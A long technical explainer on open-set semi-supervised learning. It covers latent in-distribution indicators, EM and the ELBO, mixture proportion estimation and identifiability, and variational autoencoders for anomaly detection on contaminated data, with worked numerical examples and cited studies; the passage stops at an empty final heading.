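# Learning which unlabelled samples are out-of-distribution: latent-indicator models, identifiability and overfitting

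## The hidden variable and how it is inferred

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled samples and many more unlabelled ones. Most methods assume that both sets contain the same classes. In open-set semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled set may also include other classes, and the samples from those classes are not marked. Suppose someone labels twenty photographs of cats and twenty of dogs, then downloads ten thousand unlabelled animal photographs. Many show cats or dogs, but some show foxes, rabbits and horses. The cats and dogs are in-distribution (ID) samples because they come from the known classes. Samples from any other source, such as the foxes, are out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier should learn from the unlabelled cats and dogs without being misled by the OOD samples, and ideally it should flag a fox as neither a cat nor a dog.

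*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) formalises the setting by drawing the labelled samples from an ID distribution, and the unlabelled training set and the test set from an open distribution that covers both ID and OOD samples. Unlabelled data are attractive because no human has to vet them, but, as Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProSub*, without vetting nobody can guarantee that they contain only known classes. Bazell and Miller note in *Class Discovery in Galaxy Classification* that astronomers who inspect 1% of a database may miss whole classes of object, and that a new instrument may record things that current theory does not include. In *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) study pools in which the known classes also occur in very unequal numbers.

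Anomaly detection on contaminated data resembles this problem but starts with less information, because the training set is an unlabelled mix of mostly normal samples and some anomalies. A simple case is the straight-line fit in *Data analysis recipes* (Hogg, Bovy and Lang, 2010), where some data points are bad and nobody knows which. Telling them apart depends entirely on assuming that good points lie near a line, within their measurement errors, and that bad points scatter widely. By contrast, the forty labelled cats and dogs have a known status before training begins. The same mathematics covers both problems, and the labels enter it in one place.

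### The mixture and the posterior

Give every photograph x a binary indicator s, equal to 1 if the photograph is ID and 0 if it is OOD. Let π be the ID share, the fraction of the unlabelled pool that is ID, so that 1 − π is the contamination. Write p_in(x) for the density of ID samples and p_out(x) for the density of OOD samples. One can then picture the pool as the result of a repeated two-step draw: choose s = 1 with probability π or s = 0 with probability 1 − π, then draw a photograph from the matching density. Summing over the two possible values of s gives the density of the pool:

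p(x) = π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x)

This is a mixture model with two components. The ID component may itself be a mixture of cats and dogs. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, giving each known class and the novel class its own share and density.

Bayes' rule turns the mixture round. The joint density of "this photograph, and it is ID" is π p_in(x). Dividing by the total density of the photograph gives the posterior, the probability that the sample is ID given what the model can measure about it:

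P(s = 1 | x) = π p_in(x) / [π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x)]

Suppose a photograph has p_in = 2.0 and p_out = 0.5, in a pool with π = 0.6. (A density can exceed 1, because only its integral must equal 1.) The ID term is 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 and the OOD term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the posterior probability that the photograph is ID is 1.2/1.4, about 0.86. The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the density ratio is 2.0/0.5 = 4, so the posterior odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7.

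The posterior also depends strongly on π. If the ID share drops to 0.2 while the photograph and the two densities stay the same, the prior odds fall to 0.25, the product to 1, and the posterior to 0.5. This matters in practice because π is usually unknown, and Liu and colleagues show that the data do not determine it without further assumptions.

A density over whole photographs is hard to estimate, but x need not be the raw image. Wallin and colleagues apply the formula to a score between 0 and 1 for each image, which measures how closely the network's features align with those of the labelled classes. They model the score with one Beta distribution for ID samples and one for OOD samples. A Beta distribution is a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, so four parameters describe both densities.

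If the indicators were known, the likelihood of the pool would contain one factor for each photograph, taken from p_in where s = 1 and from p_out where s = 0. *On the Impact of Cepheid Outliers on the Distance Ladder* (2015) writes the likelihood in this form for Cepheids, the pulsating stars that astronomers use to measure distances. Because the indicators are unknown, one must sum over all 2^N possible settings for N samples. Each indicator affects only its own factor, so the sum equals a product of N two-term sums, each of which is the mixture density above. *Data analysis recipes* uses the same step to replace an exponential number of alternatives with a few parameters. It also defends a crude choice for p_out, a broad Gaussian, on the grounds that the benefit comes from modelling the bad points at all, even if the model is wrong in detail. That defence suits a line fit with a few stray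 points but is weaker for a pool of photographs, where the OOD samples may be numerous and may look much like dogs.

### The evidence lower bound and EM

Training means choosing the parameters θ (those of p_in and p_out, together with π) to maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of log p(x) over the pool. This is awkward to do directly because each p(x) is a sum over the two components, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into a separate term for each. Variational inference instead maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood that does split this way.

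Pick any number q between 0 and 1 as a trial probability that s = 1 for one photograph. Multiply and divide each term of the mixture by its trial probability:

log p(x) = log { q · [π p_in(x) / q] + (1 − q) · [(1 − π) p_out(x) / (1 − q)] }

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a weighted average. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

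log p(x) ≥ q log [π p_in(x) / q] + (1 − q) log [(1 − π) p_out(x) / (1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Expanding the logarithms gives q times the log of the ID term, plus (1 − q) times the log of the OOD term, plus the entropy of q, which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 or 1.

To find the best q, set the derivative of the bound to zero. The constants cancel and leave

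q / (1 − q) = π p_in(x) / [(1 − π) p_out(x)]

which is the posterior in odds form. The best trial probability is therefore the exact posterior. Call it r. One can also substitute π p_in(x) = r p(x) into the bound, which then becomes log p(x) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and r, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions agree. At q = r the bound touches the log-likelihood.

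For the photograph from before, the log-likelihood is log 1.4, about 0.34. Setting q = 0.5 gives a bound of about −0.02. A hard decision that the photograph is ID, q = 1, gives log 1.2, about 0.18. At q = 6/7, both fractions inside the logarithms equal 1.4, so the bound equals the log-likelihood.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, follows by improving the bound in q and θ alternately. In the E-step, hold θ fixed and set each photograph's q to its posterior r_i. In the M-step, hold the r_i fixed and choose θ to maximise

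Σ r_i [log π + log p_in(x_i)] + Σ (1 − r_i) [log(1 − π) + log p_out(x_i)]

The entropy drops out because it does not depend on θ. Every photograph now helps to fit both densities, in proportion to its posterior. The update for π is the average of the r_i over the pool, the same rule that Liu and colleagues derive for their class shares. The likelihood cannot fall, because the bound equals the log-likelihood after the E-step, the M-step cannot lower the bound, and the new log-likelihood is at least as high as the bound.

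That guarantee is limited because EM climbs to a local maximum that depends on its starting values, as Teh notes in *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, so a poor start can lead to a poor split. Exact EM would also require a pass over all ten thousand photographs before each update, which is impractical while a neural network is changing. *A View of the EM Algorithm* (Neal and Hinton, 1998) shows that the E-step and the M-step maximise the same function, so an algorithm can recompute the posterior of a single sample, leave the others unchanged, and still make progress on that function. Recomputing posteriors only for the current batch of photographs relies on the same idea.

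### Learning without OOD labels

The procedure can fit a density for foxes in the running example, even though nobody has labelled a fox, because the forty labelled photographs have known indicators, with s = 1 throughout training. Heindl and Scharinger derive how labelled samples affect the general case in *Notes on Semi-Supervised Expectation Maximization*. The labelled samples add a term to the objective that does not involve q, so the E-step is the same as it would be without labels. In the M-step, labelled samples count in full, while each unlabelled sample is weighted by its posterior.

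In this invented example of a single update, each photograph has a score, and the model tracks the mean score of each component. Two labelled photographs score 0.9 and 0.7. Three unlabelled ones score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with current ID posteriors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The new ID mean is the weighted sum 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.72 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 2.58, divided by the total weight of 3.5, or about 0.74. The OOD mean uses only the unlabelled photographs, with weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and is 0.42/1.5 = 0.28. The two means have moved apart without any OOD labels, and the next E-step will use them to sharpen the posteriors.

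We can estimate p_in from the labelled photographs and the mixture p from the pool, then subtract to get p_out = (p − π p_in)/(1 − π). For the photograph with posterior 0.86, this gives (1.4 − 1.2)/0.4 = 0.5. The result depends on π and on the labelled cats being typical of the cats in the pool. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume the second condition, that labelled and unlabelled samples within each known class follow the same distribution. If all twenty labelled cats were tabbies, the subtraction would leave the pool's Siamese cats in p_out along with the foxes.

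A related error can arise when estimating π. Heindl and Scharinger include the labelled samples when they update each component's share, which is right if the labelled and unlabelled samples come from one common draw. In the running example they do not, because a person picked the forty labelled photographs for showing cats and dogs. Counting them would push the estimated ID share upwards. Liu and colleagues average over the unlabelled samples alone.

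The idea predates deep learning. Miller and Browning (2003), in *A mixture model framework for class discovery and outlier detection*, allowed unlabelled points to belong either to known classes or to undiscovered ones. The version that Bazell and Miller applied to galaxies treats the absence of a label as data. Each component of the mixture has its own probability of producing unlabelled samples, and EM fits these probabilities together with the densities. Only known classes contain labelled samples, so a component that accounts almost entirely for unlabelled samples becomes a candidate new class. Bazell and Miller tested this and a neural-network alternative on two catalogues of 5,217 and 54,007 objects. They hid every label from one or two classes and kept about 10% of the labels elsewhere. They report up to 57% lower classification error than a neural network that used only the labelled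 data. The objects had 12 and 6 measured features respectively, few enough for a mixture of simple densities to be plausible. Photographs are a harder case, so later methods build the indicator on features or scores from a neural network.

### Three ways to represent the indicator

How an algorithm stores or computes its current estimate of each s affects how many parameters it has to fit.

The model can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a sample is out-of-distribution whenever it is needed. This adds no parameters beyond those of the two densities, p_in and p_out, and Wallin and colleagues use only four Beta parameters for these. However, the score still comes from a network, and Wallin and colleagues observe that networks trained this way quickly overfit the small labelled set. A flexible density model for p_in or p_out would also add many parameters.

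Another option is to keep a free value for each sample and alternate between updating these values and updating the network. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, describe an earlier open-set method, MTCF, that alternates in this way between network weights and a score for each unlabelled sample. The values are not a function of the image, so they cannot by themselves classify a new image. If they are unconstrained and maximise the ELBO, the best value for each is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If they must be exactly 0 or 1, the best choice is the posterior rounded to the nearer of the two. Free values give something other than the posterior or its rounded value only when the algorithm adds another constraint or optimises a different loss.

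The remaining option is a parameterised detector, a network or output head with its own trained weights that classifies the photograph as ID or OOD. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) uses such a classifier, but to infer ordinary class labels rather than an ID indicator. For unlabelled texts, the classifier supplies the trial probabilities q in the ELBO, and training adjusts its weights to raise the bound. The part of the bound for labelled texts does not contain the classifier, so the objective includes an extra classification loss to train it on them.

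Applying that template to the indicator is difficult because every labelled photograph has s = 1, so a detector that classifies everything as ID achieves a perfect labelled loss. Saito and colleagues avoid this by using one sub-classifier for each known class. A labelled cat is a positive example for the cat sub-classifier and can serve as a negative one for the dog sub-classifier. This gives the detector negatives to learn from, but they all come from known classes and include no out-of-distribution examples such as foxes. Of the three representations, only the parameterised detector adds weights specifically for the ID decision, and with forty labelled photographs those weights can overfit.

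### Pseudo-labels, FixMatch and AUROC

The posterior helps the classifier only if it changes what the classifier learns from the pool. Most current methods learn from the pool using pseudo-labels, where the model's own prediction on an unlabelled sample serves as its training label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version of this technique that Yuan and colleagues still use as their base framework in 2026. It makes a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled photograph, flipped or shifted by a few pixels, and computes its class probabilities. If the largest reaches a threshold of 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label; otherwise the photograph contributes nothing at that step. FixMatch then distorts the same photograph heavily and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label from the distorted copy. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of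 small images in ten classes, it reached 88.61% accuracy.

The threshold only tests how confidently the classifier chooses between cat and dog, so a fox can pass it. If the classifier gives a fox a 0.97 probability of being a dog, FixMatch trains on that error. The mixture model can reduce the effect of such errors if we multiply each photograph's pseudo-label loss by its posterior probability of being in-distribution. A fox with a posterior of 0.1 then gets a tenth of the weight of a dog with a posterior of 1.

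Researchers usually measure how well a method tells ID from OOD samples by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ID sample scores as more ID than a randomly chosen OOD sample, with 0.5 as chance. Wallin and colleagues used it to test FixMatch on open-set pools. With 1,000 labels from CIFAR-10 and OOD images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, FixMatch raised accuracy on the known classes from 54.5% to 92.7% compared with training on the labels alone. This accuracy was better than that of five of the six open-set methods in the comparison, but FixMatch's AUROC was only 0.66. With the two datasets swapped and 2,500 labels, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 72.0% while AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. On these benchmarks, FixMatch fails more clearly at detection than at classification, although Saito and colleagues motivate their work with the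 harm that outliers do to classification.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a wrong value of π in a latent-indicator model. Such an error multiplies every sample's posterior odds by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. A model can rank every dog above every fox and still assign the foxes posteriors of 0.9, so that their false pseudo-labels enter training at nearly full weight.

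## When the data cannot determine the share of unknowns

The posterior in a latent-indicator model depends on the ID share π, so computing it requires a value for π. In the simplest version of the problem, there is one set of photographs labelled as ID and one unlabelled pool, and cats and dogs count as a single ID class. Finding π from these two sets is called mixture proportion estimation in statistics, and the setting is called positive-unlabelled learning in machine learning, where the ID samples are the positives.

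Suppose both sets are infinitely large, so that p_in and the pool density p are known exactly. The unknowns are π and p_out, and their only constraint is p = π p_in + (1 − π) p_out. That gives one equation for each x, but the unknowns are p_out(x) for each x and also π.

### Many splits fit the same pool

Take the true split and any number γ between 0 and π. Now move a share γ of the pool from the ID component to the OOD component:

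p(x) = (π − γ) p_in(x) + (1 − π + γ) p′_out(x)

p′_out(x) = [γ p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x)] / (1 − π + γ)

The new p′_out is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a valid density. Substituting it into the upper line cancels the two γ p_in terms and gives back the original mixture. Both splits therefore produce the same pool density, and no amount of data can distinguish them. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) gives this argument and points out that it holds even when γ = π, where the pool contains no ID samples and p′_out equals p.

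A pool that is half ID and half OOD can also be described, by setting γ = 0.2, as 0.3 ID plus 0.7 of a component that is 29% ID (0.2/0.7) and 71% OOD (0.5/0.7). Suppose the pool contains 10,000 photographs, of which 5,000 show cats and dogs, the known classes. In the second description, 3,000 of these come from the ID component, and the other 2,000 come from an unknown source that also produces the foxes, rabbits and horses. The densities are consistent with both descriptions, although a person would immediately reject the second because cats and dogs belong to the known classes whichever source produced them. Liu and colleagues extend the proof to several known classes by shrinking all their shares by the same factor and giving the remainder to the novel class.

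The posterior equals π p_in(x)/p(x). Both densities are fixed, so the posterior is proportional to π. A photograph with p_in = 2.0 and p_out = 0.5 has a density of 1.25 in the half-and-half pool and a posterior of 0.8. Under the second description, its posterior is (0.3 × 2.0)/1.25 = 0.48, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard it.

The order of the photographs does not change, however, and Blanchard and colleagues build a detector on that fact. They divide the pool density by the ID density:

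p(x)/p_in(x) = π + (1 − π) p_out(x)/p_in(x)

As long as the pool contains some OOD samples, the left side rises whenever p_out/p_in rises. An ideal classifier trained to separate the labelled ID photographs from the pool therefore ranks photographs in the same order as one trained on true OOD labels. One can also use the labelled photographs to estimate how many ID samples a threshold would wrongly reject, and so choose the threshold without knowing π. VPU, a positive-unlabelled method, likewise trains its classifier without an estimate of π. Training a classifier to separate the two sets fails when the pool has no OOD samples, because both sets then follow the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues measured an AUROC near 0.5 in that case. Weighting pseudo-labels by the posterior still requires a value for π, because the ranking alone does not determine the posterior.

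### Irreducibility and the identifiable upper bound

Blanchard and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that p_out is not itself a mixture containing p_in, a condition now known as irreducibility. Formally, no γ > 0 and no density q satisfy p_out = γ p_in + (1 − γ) q. The component that is 29% ID violates this condition by construction. They prove that whenever the pool differs from the ID distribution, exactly one split has an irreducible OOD component, and that split has the largest possible ID share.

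The largest possible share is easy to write down. The ID part of the mixture, π p_in(x), cannot exceed p(x) at any x, so π can be no larger than the smallest value of p(x)/p_in(x). Call that value κ. (Strictly it is an infimum that ignores sets of probability zero.) Substituting the mixture for p gives

κ = min p(x)/p_in(x) = π + (1 − π) min p_out(x)/p_in(x)

κ depends only on p and p_in, so unlimited data determine it without any assumption about p_out. It is always an upper bound on π. Under irreducibility, the last minimum is zero and κ equals π; otherwise, κ exceeds π.

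In the following invented example, a score sorts photographs into three bands, and half of the pool is ID. In one version, no OOD photograph scores high. In the other, some OOD photographs score high because they show foxes that look like dogs.

| Fraction of photographs in each band | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| OOD, no lookalikes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pool, no lookalikes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
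| Pool divided by ID | 0.50 | 0.83 | 4.50 |
| OOD, with lookalikes | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Pool, with lookalikes | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Pool divided by ID | 0.60 | 0.83 | 3.90 |

The smallest ratio equals the true share, 0.50, when there are no lookalikes, but it is 0.60 when there are. More data would make the 0.60 estimate more precise without correcting it.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) restates irreducibility in terms of the posterior probability that a sample is ID. The highest value this posterior can reach is π/κ, which is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, in the version with lookalikes. Irreducibility therefore holds exactly when some ID samples are certain to be ID, or come arbitrarily close to certainty. This is possible even if the two distributions overlap everywhere. For example, two bell curves of equal width and different centres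 overlap everywhere, but the ratio p_out/p_in falls towards zero far out on the ID side.

### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to π under irreducibility as both samples grow, but there is no general bound on how large the samples must be. They prove that for any estimator and any sample sizes, the average error on some distributions exceeds a constant that does not depend on the sample sizes.

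As an artificial example, suppose OOD photographs follow the ID distribution except that they never fall in a small region that holds one ID photograph in a million. This p_out is irreducible, because p_out/p_in is zero in that region. With forty labelled photographs and a pool of ten thousand, the chance that any of them lands there is about 1% at most. If none does, the labelled set and the pool look the same whether the pool is 10% or 90% ID. A few million more photographs would be enough to tell these cases apart, but not if the region held only one ID photograph in a billion.

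For the same reason, guarantees that hold for every distribution can bound π only from above. Blanchard and colleagues derive an upper confidence bound on π from finite samples and prove that no useful lower bound exists, apart from special cases such as a finite set of possible samples. Outside those cases, it is therefore possible to establish that a pool contains OOD photographs, but not that it contains none.

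Their upper bound comes from a simple count. Take any rule that accepts some photographs as ID. The accepted part of the pool must include at least the pool's ID photographs that pass the rule, so

π ≤ (fraction of the pool accepted) / (fraction of ID samples accepted)

Each rule gives a valid bound, and the best rule gives the tightest bound. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that searching over a rich enough set of rules is computationally infeasible. Its method searches only over the thresholds of one trained classifier.

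### The best-bin estimator

Garg and colleagues call their method best bin estimation. It picks a threshold, and the samples that score above it form the "top bin".

1. Split the labelled ID samples and the pool into a training part and a held-out part. Train a classifier on the training part to separate labelled samples from pool samples, so that a high score means "looks like the labelled ones".
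2. Score the held-out samples. For every threshold c, compute q_in(c), the fraction of ID samples that score at least c, and q_pool(c), the same fraction for the pool.
3. Compute the ratio q_pool(c)/q_in(c) and add a penalty for sampling error. For n_in held-out ID samples, n_pool held-out pool samples and an error probability δ, the penalty is [√(log(4/δ)/2n_in) + √(log(4/δ)/2n_pool)]/q_in(c), apart from a factor slightly above 1.
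4. Choose the threshold with the smallest sum, and return its ratio without the penalty.

The ratio equals π + (1 − π) q_out(c)/q_in(c), where q_out(c) is the fraction of OOD samples above the threshold. Raising the threshold usually removes OOD samples faster than ID samples, which reduces the bias, but it also leaves fewer samples to count, which increases the noise. The penalty stops the search before the noise dominates.

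Suppose there are 10,000 held-out samples of each kind and δ = 0.1. The penalty is then about 0.027/q_in. At a threshold of 0.5, 90% of ID samples and 56% of the pool pass, so the ratio is 0.62 and the sum of ratio and penalty is 0.65. At 0.9, the fractions are 50% and 26%, so the ratio is 0.52 and the sum is 0.57. At 0.99, the fractions are 5% and 2.4%, and the ratio drops to 0.48, but the penalty rises to 0.54 and the sum exceeds 1. The sum is smallest at 0.9, so the method uses that threshold and returns its ratio, 0.52.

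Forty labels are far too few for this guarantee. With twenty of them held out, the labelled term of the penalty alone is 0.30/q_in, or 0.61 when half the ID samples pass. Reducing it from 0.61 to 0.05 takes about 3,000 held-out ID samples. The actual error may be much smaller than these worst-case figures, but one cannot prove that from the formula.

The estimate converges to π if the classifier has a pure top bin, meaning that a fixed, positive fraction of ID samples and no OOD samples pass some threshold. The error then shrinks as one over the square root of the smaller sample size. This condition is stronger than irreducibility because it concerns a particular classifier and requires a bin of reasonable size. The one-in-a-million region would technically qualify, but the error bound has q_in in its denominator and would be too large to be useful.

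Garg and colleagues tested the method with a true share of 0.5. The average error was 0.011 on film reviews and 0.023 on handwritten 1s against 7s. It was 0.176 on CIFAR-10 cats against dogs with a ResNet image classifier, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1. These figures are optimistic because they stopped training when the classifier was most accurate on true labels, which a real user would not have. With longer training, the network memorises ID photographs in the pool as negatives and the estimate gets worse.

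To counter this, they re-estimate π at every epoch, remove that fraction of the pool, starting with the samples that score as most ID, and train on the rest as OOD. They begin this loop after some ordinary training, because early estimates of π are often close to 1 and using them would remove nearly the whole pool. The method cut the cats-and-dogs error to 0.078 without a chosen stopping point. On CIFAR-10 divided into its first and last five classes, it reduced the ResNet's error from 0.091 to 0.026 but raised that of a simpler fully connected network from 0.177 to 0.225. Garg and colleagues describe their method as best on all datasets, but this is true only with the right network for each.

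### When no sample is certainly in-distribution

Zhu and colleagues describe real problems where irreducibility fails. A physicist may want the share of gamma rays that come from caesium-137, but background radiation covers every energy at which caesium emits. A company may want the share of people who will buy a product, but no customer profile makes a purchase certain. Health researchers may want the share of people who report a condition that many sufferers conceal. In each case the highest posterior stays below 1, and standard estimators converge to κ instead of π.

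The resulting bias is worst when the true share is small. In one of their synthetic tests, the ID samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while most OOD samples follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The ratio p_out/p_in has a minimum of about 0.09, near x = −1. With π = 0.5 that gives κ ≈ 0.54, a modest error. With π = 0.1 it gives κ ≈ 0.18, nearly double the true share.

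Their remedy starts from Bayes' rule. Since the posterior equals π p_in(x)/p(x), it follows that

π = P(s = 1 | x) · p(x)/p_in(x)

for every x that ID samples can produce. Knowing the true posterior at a single such x would be enough to recover π. More generally, it is enough to know the highest posterior in some region, which one multiplies by the smallest density ratio there. Irreducibility is the special case where the region covers all ID samples and the highest posterior is 1.

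To use this with existing estimators, Zhu and colleagues thin the pool. They keep each sample with a probability that is at least its posterior and, somewhere, no more than the highest posterior in the region. This removes only OOD mass. They then run a standard estimator and multiply the result by the fraction of the pool they kept. In the table's version with lookalikes, high-scoring photographs have a posterior of 0.83, so 83% of them are kept, along with all the other photographs. The high band shrinks from 0.36 to 0.30 of the original pool, and 94% of the pool remains. The smallest ratio is now (0.30/0.94)/0.60 = 0.53, and 0.53 × 0.94 gives the true share, 0.5. If the assumed posterior is too high everywhere, some bias remains, but never more than before.

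They tried this on four estimators in ten settings where irreducibility fails, and it lowered the average error in 38 of the 40 comparisons. On gamma-ray spectra, one estimator's error fell from 0.163 to 0.042. The benchmark tests favoured the method because Zhu and colleagues built them to supply the extra information it needs. They acknowledge that users must know something about the posterior and may have to work out the thinning rule separately for each application. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) objects more sharply that the required highest posterior is usually unavailable in practice, and proposes other assumptions. For photographs, an expert would have to say how likely the most dog-like images are to show dogs, which is close to labelling them.

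### Assumptions about the shape of the components

Another way to identify π is to restrict the form of the densities. Liu and colleagues assume that every class, including the novel one, is an exponential reweighting of a common baseline density p_0:

p_k(x) = p_0(x) exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α_k and β_k are parameters for class k. The baseline can have any shape. For images, Liu and colleagues suggest taking φ from a layer of a pretrained network.

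The formula rules out the construction used in the non-identifiability proof. Take φ(x) = x, and suppose part of the baseline class is moved into the novel class, where it makes up a fraction w of the samples. The novel class then has density p_0(x)[w + (1 − w) exp(α + β · x)]. A constant plus an exponential is not an exponential of this form, so the new density falls outside the model. Liu and colleagues prove that all shares and densities are identifiable if the classes have distinct, non-zero β_k relative to the baseline, the novel class has a positive share, and no feature in φ is redundant. The classes may overlap, and the estimation error shrinks at the usual square-root rate, so they can also give confidence intervals.

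They ran simulations with three known classes and one novel class, all bell-shaped with equal spread, so the assumption held exactly. Their estimates had a bias of at most 1% of the true shares, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true shares 93% to 95% of the time. PULSE, a 2022 method that relies on separability, was off by up to 12.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method and PULSE on 2,000 mobile phones with the most expensive price class hidden. The true novel share was 0.4. Their method estimated 0.414 and PULSE estimated 0.388, which was slightly closer. But PULSE divided the remaining share poorly among the three known classes, estimating 0.112, 0.133 and 0.368 when each should have been 0.2. These errors reduced its classification accuracy to 78.9%, compared with 94.5% for their method. The results support the exponential model as a classifier but provide little evidence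 that it is better at separating known from unknown. Liu and colleagues do not establish what happens when the formula is wrong.

*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) relies on independence between features instead. It assumes that several sets of samples mix the same components in different proportions, and that within each component some pair of features is independent. A labelled ID set and a pool are two such sets.

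Independence helps because any covariance between two independent features must come from mixing ID and OOD samples. Suppose two features are independent among ID samples and also among OOD samples, and their OOD averages differ from their ID averages by a and b respectively. In a blend with weight w on the ID component, their covariance is w(1 − w)ab, which is zero only when the blend is purely ID or purely OOD. So one can subtract increasing amounts of p_in from the pool until the covariance in the remainder reaches zero. The amount subtracted is then π. Kanamori and colleagues prove a general version that compares whole distributions and also covers components without the independent pair, provided that their dependences do not happen to cancel.

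Researchers can test this assumption by checking on held-out data whether two features of a recovered component are independent. They cannot test irreducibility, because the labelled set and the pool determine κ but not whether κ equals π. Failing the independence test reveals a problem, but passing it does not prove that the component is the true one. In experiments on flow cytometry, which measures individual cells, Kanamori and colleagues report better recovery than clustering, factorisation and pairwise proportion estimation.

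The assumption may well fail for the animal photographs. Foxes and rabbits together form the OOD component, and if they differ on both features, the features are dependent within that component, by the same covariance formula. One could treat each species as a separate component, but the theory requires at least as many differently mixed sets as there are components.

### Swapped components

All of these methods start from samples of p_in. Anomaly detection on contaminated data has no such samples, so the indicator can label inliers as outliers and outliers as inliers. This can happen because swapping p_in with p_out and π with 1 − π leaves the mixture density unchanged. *Rates of Convergence of Maximum Smoothed Log-Likelihood Estimators for Semi-Parametric Multivariate Mixtures* (2025) states that relabelling the components of a mixture never changes the observed distribution. This holds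 even under assumptions strong enough to identify everything else about the model.

The likelihood therefore has two equally high peaks, and the starting values determine which one EM converges to. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 at one peak has an AUROC of 0.1 at the other, because it separates the groups just as well but swaps their labels. Kanamori and colleagues note that, in positive-unlabelled learning, a sample from a known component removes the ambiguity. Without one, a user needs some asymmetry between the groups, such as an assumed majority of normal samples or the difference in scatter that the line fit relies on.

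### An OOD density that absorbs the pool

Labels prevent swapping but not absorption, which is the extreme case γ = π from the non-identifiability proof. If p_out is flexible enough to represent the whole pool, the model can set p_out = p and π = 0 and fit the pool as well as the true split does. The labelled photographs do not penalise this solution, because their likelihood depends only on p_in, which can still fit them perfectly. On a finite pool, a flexible p_out can even reach a higher likelihood than the true split by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

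EM cannot correct a wrong share π′ once it has the correct p_in and a p_out that makes the mixture match the pool. The next update sets the share to the average over the pool of the posterior π′ p_in(x)/p(x). Because p_in integrates to 1, the ratio p_in(x)/p(x) averages 1 over the pool, so the new share is again π′. Every split in the non-identifiability proof is therefore a fixed point, and EM stays at whichever one it reaches first. The guarantee that the likelihood never falls still holds, but the likelihood is the same at all these splits.

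In semi-supervised training the damage is gradual. If π′ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, every pseudo-label has 60% of its proper weight. If π′ is 0, the classifier learns only from its forty labelled photographs.

Absorption in the other direction, with π = 1 and p_in = p, conflicts only weakly with the labels. In a half-and-half pool, p is at least half of the true p_in everywhere, so the log-likelihood of the forty labelled photographs falls by at most 40 × log 2, or about 28. A flexible p_in could recover that much by fitting noise in ten thousand unlabelled photographs.

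Practical systems therefore restrict the model before training. RVAE, a robust variational autoencoder, uses a fixed OOD density, and Latent Outlier Exposure (LOE) assumes a contamination rate. If p_in is known, fixing π also fixes p_out by subtraction. A value of π above κ makes p_out negative somewhere, so the data can rule out such values. If π is set too low, p_out is always a valid density, but it includes some of the cats and dogs.

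## Variational autoencoders with a clean-or-outlier gate

Fixing the OOD density in advance leaves only the ID density to learn, and a neural network can do that. One common choice is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a sample x, such as a photograph or a row of a table, into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers z, called the latent code. The decoder turns a code back into a distribution over samples, p_θ(x|z). Codes have a standard Gaussian prior p(z), so the density of x is the integral of p(z) p_θ(x|z) over all codes. That integral is intractable, so training maximises an ELBO in which the code is the hidden variable:

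E[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's output and E averages over codes drawn from it. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the sample from its code. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(z|x) from the prior, limits how much information the code can hold about each sample.

A VAE trained on clean data reconstructs unfamiliar samples badly, so many anomaly detectors use the reconstruction term as their score. Contamination makes this score less reliable because the network learns to reconstruct the outliers too. Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, replaced 10% of a set of handwritten digits with images of random noise, and the trained VAE also reconstructed the noise. On brain scans with simulated damage, the VAE's reconstruction error gave a pixel-level AUROC of 0.20, meaning that damaged pixels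 usually scored as more normal than healthy ones. *VSCOUT* (2026) describes the same failure in process monitoring, where a VAE trained on historical records learns shifts in the process as part of normal operation. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also warns that individual losses may not separate inliers from anomalies, and uses the course of training instead.

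### One gate for each cell

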